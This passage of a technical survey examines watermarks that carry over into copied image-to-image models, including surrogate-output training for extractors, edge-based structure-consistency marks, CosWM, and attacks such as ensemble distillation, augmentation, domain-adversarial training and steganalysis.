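The same thing can be seen in a single pixel. Say its clean value is 100 and the mark adds 2. A surrogate that outputs 102 has a squared error of 0, and one that outputs 100 has a squared error of 4. Real surrogates also make mistakes at their main task, so suppose there are three inputs that the surrogate cannot tell apart, with clean answers of 98, 100 and 102. The marked targets are then 100, 102 and 104. The surrogate has to give a single answer $z$ for all three, and its average squared error is

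$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[(z-100)^2 + (z-102)^2 + (z-104)^2\big] = \tfrac{8}{3} + (z-102)^2.$$

The best output is 102, the mean of the marked targets. Outputting 100, the mean of the clean values, adds 4 to the error. The $\tfrac{8}{3}$ error comes from the surrogate's inability to tell the inputs apart and is the same with or without the mark. So even a mediocre copy has a lower loss with the mark than without it.

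*Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) explains that the best prediction is the mean of the possible targets under squared error and the median under absolute error. Adding 2 to every target raises both by 2, so someone copying the model cannot avoid the watermark by switching between these losses.

The rule also explains why every output has to carry the same mark. If the owner added 2 to the pixel in a random half of the images and subtracted 2 in the other half, the mean target would return to 100 and the copied model would not reproduce the mark. Lehtinen and colleagues used this effect to train networks to remove noise from photographs without showing them any noise-free ones. Their network scored 31.61 dB with noisy targets and 31.63 dB with clean targets. In another test they covered the training photographs with random text, and a network trained to minimise absolute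 error learned to remove it. A watermark would disappear in the same way if its position changed from image to image, as it does when a copyist crops or rotates the training images.

### Limits of the guarantee

Zhang and colleagues argue that a good surrogate must learn the mark, because one that doesn't will have a higher loss than the simple solution $M(a) + \delta$. This is correct for the lowest possible loss, but training usually stops well above that, and the mark accounts for very little of the remaining loss.

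In the X-ray experiments, the marked images scored 47.29 dB against the unmarked ones, a mean squared error of about 1.2. One of the better surrogates scored 23.55 dB, a mean squared error of about 287. If the second figure measures the distance from the target model's outputs, leaving out the mark would raise that surrogate's loss by only about 0.4%. But the mark has an advantage over other fine detail because it pushes the surrogate's weights in a similar direction for every image, while many other errors differ from image to image and partly cancel out.

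The argument also assumes that $\delta$ is constant. When Zhang and colleagues magnified the difference between marked and unmarked images tenfold, they could see no trace of the logo, and they concluded that the embedder does something subtler than adding it. The training target is $b + r(b)$, where the change $r$ depends on the image. *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering* (2025) reports that the embedder's operation has an equivalent additive form, but the added part could still differ between images. A surrogate trained with squared error can reproduce only the part of $r(b)$ that it can predict from the input, and it averages out the rest, so the copy contains an altered version of the mark.

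This is more likely because the mark is held in the image's finest detail. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *High-frequency Matters*, passed 1,000 marked images through a filter that removes this detail. The images looked almost unchanged, but the extraction success rate fell to zero. Training with squared error reproduces fine detail worst, because when several sharp outputs are plausible, the network produces their blurred average. Chen and colleagues also found that a surrogate's images had unusually strong fine detail, as the marked images did, but it was distributed quite differently across frequencies.

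Finally, the mark has to affect the training loss. A latent diffusion model trains on compressed images, so a mark that compression removes has no effect on its loss. Compression removed the mark in some of Meintz and colleagues' tests.

### Training the extractor on a copy's images

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to let the extractor practise on a copy that the owner has made. After the embedder and extractor have trained together, the owner takes three more steps:

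1. Train a surrogate on inputs and marked outputs, as an attacker would. Zhang and colleagues used a U-Net with squared error.
2. Run this surrogate on the inputs and save its images, $b''$.
3. Freeze the embedder and fine-tune the extractor to return the watermark from both $b'$ and $b''$, while still returning a blank for the inputs $a$ and the unmarked outputs $b$.

The consistency term now compares watermarks extracted from both kinds of marked image. The papers call this the "adversarial training stage", although the surrogate and extractor are not trained against each other, unlike the generator and discriminator of a GAN.

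Because the embedder is frozen, this surrogate-output training changes only what the extractor can detect, not what an attacker's copy learns. If the success rate on a copy rises from 0% to 100%, the copy's images must already have contained something that distinguishes them from $a$ and $b$.

However, the extractor may be detecting something other than the watermark. Every surrogate image in the fine-tuning set has the logo as its correct answer, so the extractor could learn to return the logo whenever it detects traces of a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method works on unfamiliar copies because copies trained for the same task produce similar images, and because convolutional image generators leave some of the same artefacts. A competitor's independently trained network would probably leave those artefacts too, so the extractor might also return the logo for its images.

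Chen and colleagues had a related problem, because their fine-tuned extractor returned the owner's watermark from images that contained only somebody else's hidden picture. They solved it by training another surrogate on unmarked images and adding its outputs to the fine-tuning set, with a blank as the correct answer. This trained the extractor to distinguish a marked copy from an unmarked one, which is the comparison that matters in a dispute.

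### Results for different networks and losses

The 2021 experiments tested four surrogate architectures. CNet is a plain stack of convolutional layers, Res9 and Res16 add 9 and 16 residual blocks, and the fourth is a U-Net. The owner's practice copy was a U-Net trained with squared error, so the extractor's training covered only that combination. The attacker's copies were trained on separate images, 3,000 X-rays or 6,000 photographs, and each task had 100 test images.

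Zhang and colleagues judged each extracted watermark both by the usual NC threshold of 0.95 and by a small classifier, trained during the fine-tuning stage, that decides whether a watermark is present. The table gives the success rate by NC and then by the classifier, with and without surrogate-output training.

| Surrogate and loss | X-rays, with | X-rays, without | Deraining, with | Deraining, without |
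|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNet, squared error | 93% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Res9, squared error | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Res16, squared error | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| U-Net, squared error (architecture test) | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| U-Net, squared error (loss test) | 100% / 100% | 27% / 88% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
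| U-Net, absolute error | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| U-Net, absolute error and GAN loss | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| U-Net, squared error and GAN loss | 100% / 100% | 44% / 96% | 99% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| U-Net, perceptual and GAN loss | 71% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 54% |

After training on a surrogate model's outputs, the extractor recovered the watermark from nearly every copy, including those with architectures not used in its training. The lowest result, 71%, came from a copy of an X-ray model trained without directly comparing pixels. Zhang and colleagues excluded copies trained only on perceptual loss because the images those copies produced, at 19.73 dB, were too poor to be useful.

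The figures without surrogate-output training are less reliable. Two rows of the table appear to describe the same experiment, a U-Net trained with squared error, yet for X-rays one row gives 0% by both measures and the other gives 27% and 88%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If these were separate training runs, whether the watermark can be read from a copy's output may depend partly on chance.

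The 2020 paper reports a success rate of 0% for a U-Net trained with squared error, but its figures for copies trained with a GAN loss differ from those in the 2021 paper. Without the extra training, the success rate by NC for X-ray copies fell from 98% in 2020 to 0% in 2021 with absolute error and a GAN loss, and from 100% to 44% with squared error and a GAN loss. For deraining copies trained with squared error and a GAN loss, it fell from 100% to 0%. The X-ray logo and the source of the attacker's photographs both changed between the papers, and either change could have affected the results. In 2020, the attacker's photographs came from the same collection as the owner's.

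A GAN loss might help a mark survive because it penalises blurred images, so the copy has to keep more fine detail. The high figures from 2020 fit that explanation, but the 0% for deraining in 2021 doesn't. In both papers, only surrogate-output training gives the owner a dependable result.

Chen and colleagues independently reproduced the main finding on deraining and on a task that turns photographs into 8-bit-style artwork. After training on surrogate outputs, including their extra step with unmarked images, the extractor read the watermark in every tested image from U-Net and Res16 copies. Their marks were much stronger, though, with typical errors of about 7.6 and 5.8 grey levels (30.49 and 32.89 dB), compared with 2.2 for Zhang and colleagues' deraining images. A stronger mark has a larger effect on the surrogate's loss and is presumably easier to copy.

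### Other kinds of mark

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with HiDDeN and the classical 64-bit watermark, using copied X-ray models trained with squared error. HiDDeN scored 0% on all four architectures, with and without its noise layer. The classical watermark scored 100% on the U-Net copy and 0% on the other three. Three other classical methods, which hide bits in an image's frequencies, failed completely.

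This comparison favours the new method. The version of HiDDeN with a noise layer averaged an NC of 0.72 on the marked images themselves, below the threshold of 0.95, so its failure on copies is weak evidence about distillation. The version without a noise layer is the better test because it scored 0.997 before copying. But the paper mentions no fine-tuning of HiDDeN's decoder on a surrogate's images, and Zhang and colleagues' own extractor also scored 0% in the architecture test without that step. Before fine-tuning, the deep mark did worse than the classical one on the U-Net copy.

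The picture used as the mark also matters. On X-rays, a colourful flower gave success rates by NC of 73% for CNet, 83% for Res9 and 89% for Res16, compared with 93 to 100% for the IEEE logo. Networks trained on ten different marks recovered the flower from 94 to 97% of these copies' images, perhaps because the variety made the extractor less dependent on details of a single mark. Similarly, in one of An and colleagues' experiments, a picture of peppers failed to carry over to the surrogate. Unlike the method above, though, theirs never marks the ordinary outputs.

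Changing the mark's position in the picture can reduce the need for surrogate-output training. In *Exploring Structure Consistency for Deep Model Watermarking*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) coloured the edges of objects in the hidden image instead of using a fixed logo. Without surrogate-output training, they could read this mark in 45–84% of the images, depending on the copy's architecture.

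The transfer does not require a separate embedder. In the 2021 tests, a deraining model that had learned to mark its own images passed the mark to every type of copy, with a success rate of 100%. Zhang and colleagues also marked the output of a conventional texture-smoothing algorithm and a dataset of photographs taken with high-end cameras. For each, they read the mark from 99% of the images made by a Res9 model trained on the marked images.

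### Better copies carry a clearer mark

If lower loss goes with a stronger mark, an accurate copy should be easier to identify than a poor one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on X-rays by varying the width of CNet, the number of features it computes in each layer. As the width rose from 8 to 256, the surrogate's PSNR rose from 20.77 to 23.55 dB, cutting its mean squared error by nearly half. The extraction success rate rose from 3% to 99% when measured by NC, and from 18% to 100% when measured by the classifier.

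The narrowest network escaped detection but did not remove the ribs properly, so it was of little use to a thief. A copy doesn't have to be especially good to reproduce the mark, since the widest CNet was almost always identifiable at 23.55 dB, while a U-Net in the same paper reached 25.40 dB.

The experiment supports the loss argument but does not fully confirm it. Widening a network improves its images in many ways at once, and the extractor was trained on a fairly good copy, so the narrow network's unfamiliar defects may also have made the mark harder to extract. All of these copies were trained on the service's unaltered images. An attacker who alters the images before training may be able to make an accurate copy without the mark.

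### Copying from several services at once

One way to weaken the mark is to query several services that do the same job and train on the average of their answers, which is called ensemble distillation. If $k$ deraining services return nearly the same clean photograph and only one of them adds a mark, the average target is

$$\frac{1}{k}\big[(b + \delta) + (k-1)\,b\big] = b + \frac{\delta}{k}.$$

In the one-pixel example, using four services reduces the mark from 2 grey levels to 0.5. Its effect on the squared error falls faster, by a factor of $k^2$. For the X-ray copy above, the error from leaving out the mark would drop from about 0.4% of the loss to less than 0.03%. If the other services add their own marks, each mark shrinks in the same way and the others interfere with it.

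The attacker can also skip the averaging and mix training pairs from different services. Under squared error the result should be similar, because the surrogate learns the mean of the targets for similar inputs. Under absolute error it learns the median, so less of the mark may survive. If three targets are 100 and the fourth is 102, the mean is 100.5 but the median is 100, so the mark disappears. The effect would be less clear-cut with real targets, which vary by much more than the mark.

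The closest experiment on images is in Zhang and colleagues' work on edge-based marks. They mixed unmarked pairs into the training data for a copy of a deraining model, without retraining the extractor. With 10% unmarked pairs, the extractor still recovered the mark from every image. With 50%, it recovered the mark from 68% of images, and the copy's image quality rose slightly, from 32.02 to 32.67 dB. When they instead trained a copy on marked pairs and then fine-tuned it on an equal number of unmarked ones, the extractor recovered the mark from 78% of images. An even mix corresponds roughly to copying two services, one of them marked. The result of copying four or eight services is hard to predict from this experiment.

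### A mark for classifiers that survives averaging

*Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (Charette, Chu et al., 2022) introduces CosWM, a watermark for classifiers designed to withstand ensemble distillation. It makes the model's confidence in one class rise and fall in a regular wave that only the owner knows how to look for.

The owner's secret key consists of a class $i^*$, a frequency $f$ and a random direction $v$. For each input image $x$, written as a list of pixel values, the model computes the single number $p(x) = v \cdot x$. It then changes its original probability $q$ for the chosen class to

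$$\hat{q} = \frac{q + \varepsilon\,\big(1 + \cos(f\,p(x))\big)}{1 + 2\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the mark. The other classes receive an opposite wave, so the probabilities still add up to 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and an original probability of 0.90, the service returns values between 0.82 and 0.91, depending on $p(x)$. The owner trains the model with the wave in place, which limits the loss of accuracy.

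To test a suspect model, the owner sends it images from the service's query records that the copyist probably used. The owner then plots the suspect's confidence in the chosen class against $p(x)$ and measures how strongly the points oscillate at each frequency. A copy should show a peak at $f$. Someone without the key would see only noise, and Charette and colleagues found no peak when they tried a different random direction.

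Averaging $N$ models divides the height of the wave by $N$ but leaves its frequency unchanged. The other models should not oscillate at that frequency in that direction, so the owner can recover the faint wave by combining many answers. Charette and colleagues detected the mark reliably with 100 images when the copyist had used one model and with 1,000 when the copyist had averaged eight.

They also give a theorem linking the strength of the peak to how closely the copy fits the averaged answers. The reasoning is sound for a single marked model. If the model's answers lie exactly on a cosine curve, the copy's distance from the best-fitting cosine cannot exceed its distance from those answers, so a close copy must oscillate too. This result is firmer than Zhang and colleagues' guarantee because it concerns the actual copy and the actual test. But the proof for several models has a gap, because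 it applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which do not generally satisfy it. A corrected bound would need larger constants and so would be weaker.

The experimental evidence is stronger. For each of ten marked classifiers, Charette and colleagues trained 10 copies from groups of models that included it, and 100 other models that had not learned from it. They then ranked all 110 by the strength of the mark. On CIFAR-10, CosWM and an older method based on triggers ranked the copies about equally well for groups of one or two. CosWM was clearly better for groups of four and eight, and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. It also worked when every model in the group had its own CosWM mark. Giving equal weight to the true labels when training a copy weakened the wave further, and with groups of eight the owner then had to accept a larger loss of accuracy to keep it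 detectable.

CosWM works on class probabilities and has no direct equivalent for models that return images. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested their image marks on copies made from several services. Their extractors check each image separately against a fixed threshold, so they would miss a faint trace even if it were present in a thousand images. A detector that combined evidence across images, as CosWM does across answers, might find such a trace. If the noise were independent from image to image, detecting a mark $k$ times weaker would take about $k^2$ times as many images, or about 64 times as many for a copy made from eight services.

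The owner could instead make the mark stronger, but an image watermark has to stay invisible. To offset averaging over four services, the owner would have to make the change to each pixel four times as large, which would lower PSNR by 12 dB. Zhang and colleagues' marked X-rays would drop from 47 to 35 dB and their derained photographs from 41 to 29 dB.

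## Data augmentation during copying, and watermarks that follow image structure

The loss argument assumes that the attacker trains on the service's images unchanged. But people who train image models usually crop, flip, rotate or resize each picture at random first, to make a limited set of pictures more varied. This is called data augmentation. In an image-to-image task, they change the input and output of each pair in the same way, so the two still match. An attacker who does this can end up with a copied model that has no watermark, without knowing there was one.

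Such augmentation is standard for these tasks. *Analyzing the Training Dynamics of Image Restoration Transformers* (2025) lists random flips, rotations and crops as "basic augmentations" for networks that remove rain from images or otherwise repair them. *Unified Removal of Raindrops and Reflections* (2026) trains its first network on randomly flipped crops of 256 by 256 pixels, and its second on larger crops that are also randomly resized and rotated.

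Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in their 2021 paper on deep watermarking that random cropping and resizing defeat a fixed logo. They then proposed a replacement in *Exploring Structure Consistency*, also from 2021. Zhang, Chen and colleagues added further tests in the 2024 journal version, *Robust Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks via Structure Consistency*.

### Why a fixed mark disappears

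Suppose the attacker applies a different random transformation $T_i$ to each pair. If $T_i$ is linear, as cropping is, the marked target becomes

$$T_i(b_i + \delta) = T_i(b_i) + T_i(\delta).$$

The surrogate receives the transformed input $T_i(a_i)$ and has to predict this sum. It can predict $T_i(b_i)$, because the input shows the same scene at the same angle. But the input doesn't show where $T_i(\delta)$ lies, because the logo is unrelated to the scene. If the attacker rotated every pair by the same 10 degrees, the surrogate could still learn the logo at that angle.

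Random cropping recreates the earlier one-pixel case in which the mark adds 2 in half of the images and subtracts 2 in the other half. Suppose the logo brightens some spots by 2 and darkens others by 2, and cropping is equally likely to place either kind of spot on the pixel. A surrogate that adds $m$ to the clean value has an average squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m-2)^2 + (m+2)^2\big] = m^2 + 4.$$

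The best choice is $m = 0$. Before augmentation, adding 2 lowered the error from 4 to 0. With augmentation, it raises the error from 4 to 8, so the loss now penalises reproducing the mark. If the mark brightened half of the spots by 2 and left the rest unchanged, the best choice would be $m = 1$. The copy's images would then be very slightly brighter all over, with no trace of the logo's shape.

A surrogate can learn a logo in a fixed place even though a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere in an image. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that such networks get information about position from zero padding, the border of zeros commonly added around an image so that the grid of weights fits at the edges. When the surrogate trains on whole images, each part of the logo is always the same distance from the border. Random cropping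 changes that distance from one training example to the next.

Even mild cropping can cancel the watermark. In the experiments on structure consistency, the attacker used 224-by-224 crops, which can shift the mark by at most 32 pixels in each direction if the original image is 256 by 256. Chen and colleagues found that the watermark sits in an image's finest detail, so averaging over shifts of a few pixels is enough to cancel it. The same averaging would only blur a large, coarse pattern.

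Repeating the logo across the image doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues tried two repeating patterns and trained the embedder and extractor with augmentation, but the extractor still recovered nothing from any copy. Stripes, for example, fail because a crop slides them sideways, so a given pixel falls on a bright stripe in one training example and a dark stripe in another, as in the plus or minus 2 case above. Rotation also changes the direction of the stripes.

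A plain-colour watermark looks the same however the attacker crops or rotates it, so a surrogate could learn it. Zhang and colleagues reject it because the extractor's correct output would be the same for every marked image. Training could then set all the extractor's weights to zero and leave only its bias, a constant added to every result. The extractor would return the colour for unmarked images too, so its output would not be evidence of copying.

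This objection isn't conclusive. The clean term in the training loss penalises an extractor that returns the mark from unmarked images, and an owner could vary the colour during training so that the extractor has to read it from the image. A plain colour may have another weakness. If the copy learns it as a faint tint over the whole picture, that tint could look much like the ordinary colour differences between models that weren't copied.

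### Hiding colour along the edges

Zhang and colleagues solve this by attaching the mark to something in the picture. When someone rotates a photograph of a house, the roofline rotates too, and so does a mark hidden along it. The input then determines where the mark belongs, so the surrogate can learn one rule, such as "make this change wherever there is an edge", that holds for every crop. They call this structure consistency, in contrast to the "whole-image consistency" of a fixed logo.

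The system works as follows:

1. The owner converts a string of bits, standing for a company or a model version, into a colour $C$.
2. An edge detector finds the edges in the target model's output. For derained photographs this is the Sobel method, which picks out places where brightness changes sharply.
3. The system paints the edges in colour $C$ on a white background to make the watermark image.
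4. The embedder hides this watermark image in the output, as it would hide a logo, so the customer doesn't see coloured edges.
5. To check a suspect image, the extractor returns either the coloured edges or a blank white image. The owner runs the edge detector on the suspect image to find where to look, averages the extracted colour there, and converts it back into bits.

During training the system picks colours at random. One embedder can therefore handle any colour, and the extractor can't simply memorise the answer.

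Edges usually take up a small part of a picture, which makes the extractor harder to train. If they cover 10% of the pixels, an extractor that always returned white would be right about the other 90%. Zhang and colleagues therefore give errors on the edges a larger weight, roughly the ratio of background to edge area, which would be 9 in this example.

The extractor must also work on altered images, so an augmentation layer sits between the embedder and the extractor, similar to the noise layer in HiDDeN. It applies flips, rotations of up to 90 degrees, crops between 64 and 256 pixels wide, and resizing to between half and double the original size. Training with all of these from the start caused serious colour shifts in the marked images. The group instead added one operation at a time, letting training settle before adding the next, and introduced the discriminator only at the end. The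 order did not affect the success rate, but leaving out resizing reduced it from 100% to 78%.

Training for the deraining task took 81 hours, compared with 33 for the fixed logo. The networks are the same size in both systems, so marking an image takes no more computation than before. After training, the owner still has to fine-tune the extractor on a surrogate's outputs.

### Eleven bits instead of a logo

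The message is a single colour, so the capacity depends on how many colours the extractor can tell apart. With brightness values from 0 to 255 in each of three channels and a step of $t$ between neighbouring values, the number of usable colours is about

$$n = \left(\frac{255}{t}\right)^3.$$

For $t = 20$, $n = 12.75^3 \approx 2{,}073$. Since $\log_2 2{,}073 \approx 11.02$, a colour can carry 11 bits. An extraction counts as successful if no channel is off by more than 10, which is half a step. Halving that tolerance to 5 raises the capacity to 14 bits but lowers the success rate from 100% to 96%. Raising it to 15 reduces the capacity to 9 bits.

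Eleven bits is far less than the raw size of a full logo, but the real loss of capacity is much smaller than that difference suggests. The fixed-logo extractor can store its logo in its weights, whereas this extractor has to read the colour from the image. The edges carry no message, because anyone can find them in the picture.

Still, 11 bits allow only 2,048 different messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code, to convert a company's details into a colour. If the hash spread companies evenly over 2,048 colours, a group of just 54 companies would be more likely than not to include two with the same colour, a problem that recognisable logos don't have.

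The new mark is also slightly more visible. Marked photographs scored 37.86 dB, against 39.98 dB for the fixed logo, so the typical error rose from 2.6 to 3.3 grey levels. The owner can adjust the balance between image quality and success rate by changing the weight of the extracting loss. Cutting the weight to a tenth raised quality to 41.46 dB but lowered the success rate to 87%. Raising the weight tenfold lowered quality to 26.85 dB, an error of nearly 12 grey levels.

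### Results on copies trained with augmentation

In the deraining experiment, the owner's images came from one public collection and the attacker's 5,000 photographs came from another. The attacker rotated pairs by up to 30 degrees, cropped them to 224 pixels and randomly resized them to 128. These changes were milder than those used to train the extractor, so the experiment doesn't test how well the mark survives augmentation outside that training.

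The group also tried two other tasks. For chest X-rays, they found the edges with Canny, another standard edge detector. For a model that turns photographs of faces into pencil portraits, they coloured only the eyes, so the extractor had to locate the eyes before recovering the mark. Marked X-rays scored 44.99 dB and marked portraits 37.73 dB.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' extraction success rates for copies trained with augmentation. The extractor had been trained on a surrogate's outputs, except in the column marked otherwise.

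| Surrogate and loss | Deraining, fixed logo | Deraining, edges | Deraining, edges, no surrogate-output training | X-rays, edges | Portraits, eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNet, squared error | 0% | 98% | 0% | 94% | 95% |
| Res9, squared error | 0% | 97% | 0% | 92% | 98% |
| Res16, squared error | 0% | 95% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| U-Net, squared error | 0% | 99% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| U-Net, absolute error | 0% | 99% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
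| U-Net, absolute error and GAN loss | 0% | 97% | 2% | 81% | 99% |
| U-Net, squared error and GAN loss | 0% | 96% | 1% | 88% | 93% |
| U-Net, perceptual loss | 0% | 57% | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| U-Net, perceptual and GAN loss | 0% | 97% | 1% | 62% | 13% |

The fixed logo scored 0% throughout, even when its training included the same augmentation layer. That layer teaches an extractor to read a rotated or cropped mark, but it can't help if the copy never learned the mark.

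Perceptual loss accounts for most of the weak results. On deraining, augmentation made little difference, since the success rate with perceptual loss alone was 57% with augmentation and 59% without. The copy seems to reproduce the mark in slightly the wrong colour. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the tolerance to 20, the success rate without augmentation rose from 59% to 98%, though the wider tolerance would leave room for only 8 bits. They explain the low portrait scores differently, saying that copies trained with perceptual loss drew bad portraits, so a thief would gain little from them.

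Training the extractor on surrogate outputs matters more when the attacker uses augmentation. Without that training, the extractor could often read the edge mark in copies trained on unaltered images, but almost never in copies trained with augmentation. The copies trained with augmentation must still have retained some trace of the mark, since fine-tuning the extractor raised the success rate to 95% or more for every architecture.

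An earlier doubt about surrogate-output training was that the extractor might learn to respond to the artefacts of any copy instead of to the watermark. The fixed-logo extractor was also trained on a copy's outputs, so if artefacts were enough, it should have returned the logo from the augmented copies too, but it returned nothing. This is good evidence against the artefact explanation but doesn't rule it out, since augmentation could change the artefacts.

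### Attackers who have unmarked images

An attacker can also weaken the mark by mixing in images from elsewhere. In the mixing test on deraining, where half of the training pairs were unmarked, the success rate for reading the mark fell only to 68%, so a mark at about half strength is evidently often readable. An attacker would need as many good pairs from elsewhere as the service supplied, and having those leaves less reason to copy the service.

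Fine-tuning a finished copy on unmarked pairs removed less of the mark than mixing did, leaving it readable in 78% of images. This is surprising, because the last images that copy trained on were all unmarked. The result probably depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts, since dropping the mark always lowers the loss on unmarked pairs.

Damaging the images was much less effective. Zhang and colleagues added noise or blur to part of the training data, changed its hue, saturation or contrast, or repainted it in the style of *The Starry Night*. Even when half of the data was damaged, the extractor's success rate stayed between 98 and 100% without retraining. The mark is a colour, but it survived changes of hue because it isn't a visible tint and half of the images still carried it intact.

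The most effective attack on the training used a domain-adversarial loss. The attacker collects clean pictures, which don't have to match any of the service's images, and trains a discriminator to tell them from marked ones. The attacker then trains the surrogate to imitate the service and to fool the discriminator, which penalises any visible or invisible sign of the mark. This cut the success rate to 43%. It also lowered the copy's PSNR from 32.3 to 28.9 dB in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 figures, so the typical error grew by about half. The journal version gives the starting PSNR as 32.02 dB.

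Zhang and colleagues consider 43% acceptable and the loss of quality a deterrent. An owner with many suspect images could make a case from 43%, because the extractor had a false-positive rate of zero. The deterrent is less certain, because GAN training is sensitive to its settings and a more careful attacker might remove as much of the mark with less loss of quality. Clean photographs are also free and plentiful, which makes this attack much easier to mount than one that needs matched pairs.

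Pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, also hurt both the mark and the copy. Removing 30% of the surrogate's weights reduced the success rate to 6% and the PSNR to 28.41 dB. The owner could recover the mark from 86% of images by widening the colour tolerance from 10 to 25 levels, but this weakens the evidence. A random colour would match in all three channels about once in 126 tries, compared with about once in 1,800 at the original tolerance. If the owner widens the tolerance after seeing the suspect's images, the suspect could argue that the match is accidental.

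Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs hidden triggers planted in classifiers, found nothing here because it assumes that the pattern stays the same from image to image. *Decoder Gradient Shield* points out that attackers can also train a network to remove the mark first, without changing how the copy is trained. *Removing Box-Free Watermarks for Image-to-Image Models via Query-Based Reverse Engineering* reports complete removal from this scheme by querying the service.

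### Later marks built to survive alteration

Several later methods also train with an augmentation layer but hide bits instead of coloured edges. *CycleGANWM* (2022) marks a CycleGAN, an image-to-image model that learns without matched pairs. In a copy made with pix2pix, which learns from matched pairs, the decoder read about 72% of the bits correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the test missed fewer than 1% of the copy's images. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) reached nearly 80% bit accuracy on a CycleGAN copied with squared error, 6 to 7 percentage points above competing methods. Its accuracy fell by about the same amount when the copyist added a GAN loss.

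*Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts* (2023) reports high success rates against noise, resizing, flipping and JPEG compression, and tests copying as a separate attack. The separate test matters because a watermark surviving edits to an image is different from it surviving in a copy model trained on edited images, as the fixed logo with its augmentation layer showed.

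The same caution applies to synchronisation. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) makes a mark much more robust to geometric changes by adding a second signal, which helps the detector correct for a rotation or crop before it checks for the mark. This works on a single edited image, but a surrogate trained on thousands of random rotations would average out a fixed signal along with the mark, so the detector could not use it for alignment.

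*HMARK* is closer to structure consistency, because it ties its message to the content of a picture. After a diffusion model was fine-tuned with LoRA on marked pictures, the detector classified 98.57% of the model's images correctly and recovered 95.07% of the bits, across various kinds of distortion. Marks tied to content have an advantage over marks tied to edges in a diffusion model, because the model trains on compressed images and may never receive the fine detail that contains an edge mark.

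## Detecting and erasing hidden images with convolutional and generative networks

An attacker can also clean the service's images before training the surrogate on them, rather than change the training itself. Security researchers had already built tools for this, to stop people smuggling messages or malware inside ordinary pictures. Some detect hidden content, and others alter every picture that passes through to destroy any hidden content.

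### Detecting the traces of embedding

Detecting hidden content is called steganalysis. Hidden content leaves a trace much fainter than the picture around it, and networks designed to recognise objects tend to lose that trace. Most of them contain pooling layers, which shrink the image by merging neighbouring values. If hiding a message raises one pixel by 1 and lowers the next by 1, their average stays the same, so a layer that averages them removes the trace.

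*Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (Boroumand, Chen and Fridrich, 2019) introduced SRNet, the best-known detector. It learns to tell clean images from marked ones by training on examples of both. *Diversified stego source* explains that SRNet's first eight convolutional layers avoid pooled inputs for the reason just given. Residual connections make it possible to train such a deep network. Many earlier detectors started with a fixed high-pass filter, which subtracts the smooth parts of a picture and keeps the fine detail. According to *Green Steganalyzer* (2023), SRNet learns its own filters instead. The paper ranks SRNet among the most powerful detectors but notes that it is large and needs heavy computation.

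The same design works on uncompressed images and on JPEG files, as *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) describes. A user who knows the hiding method can improve the network's accuracy by also giving it a map of how likely the method is to change each pixel.

SRNet has an error rate of about 10% on S-UNIWARD, a hard classical method that hides bits in textured areas. *Pytorch implementation of SRNet*, an unofficial reimplementation, reports 89.43% accuracy at 0.4 bits per pixel, or about 26,000 bits in an image of 256 by 256 pixels, and gives the original paper's accuracy as 89.77%. Smaller messages are harder to find. *Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that a later detector, GBRAS-Net, classified 87.1% of images correctly on S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel and 73.6% at 0.2.

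A copier can use a much less accurate detector than a company screening its email, because a service normally marks either all of its images or none. If a detector is right 90% of the time on both clean and marked images, it should flag about 18 out of 20 images from a service that adds a mark and about 2 out of 20 from one that doesn't. Model watermarks also change the picture more than S-UNIWARD, which alters some of the pixels by one grey level each. The typical error in Zhang and colleagues' derained photographs was 2.2 levels.

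Getting training examples is the harder part. *StegGNN* (2026) presents a deep-steganography method and tests it against SRNet, retrained on the method's own images. SRNet needed at least 100 pairs of cover and marked images to exceed 95% accuracy. That is a small number, but a copier has no pairs because the service keeps its unmarked outputs private. The copier could use clean photographs from elsewhere, but the network might then learn some other difference, such as smudges left by the deraining model, and could score 95% even if the service added no watermark.

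### What a detector is worth to a copier

A copier with a working detector can find out that a service marks its images, and then has reason to choose another service or clean the images. The copier usually can't run the owner's extractor, but can use the detector as a rough check on the cleaning. The check is rough because an image the detector doesn't flag may still contain enough of the mark for the extractor to read. The detector also doesn't recover the unmarked image, and throwing away every flagged image would leave nothing to train on.

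The owner can respond by training the embedder against a detector. Zhang and colleagues' system includes a discriminator for this purpose. Earlier, in *Generating steganographic images via adversarial training* (2017), Hayes and Danezis used adversarial training to learn a method of hiding messages instead of designing one by hand.

Training against a discriminator can't make the mark undetectable. For equal numbers of clean and marked images, the accuracy of the best possible detector is

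$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_{\mathrm{clean}}, P_{\mathrm{marked}}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of image have identical statistics and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The owner's extractor is itself a detector, because it returns a logo for marked images and a blank for clean ones. If it is right 99% of the time, TV is at least 0.98. A mark that no network could detect would be one that the extractor couldn't read either. The discriminator can only remove traces that are easy to find, and an attacker can later train a new detector against an embedder that has stopped changing.

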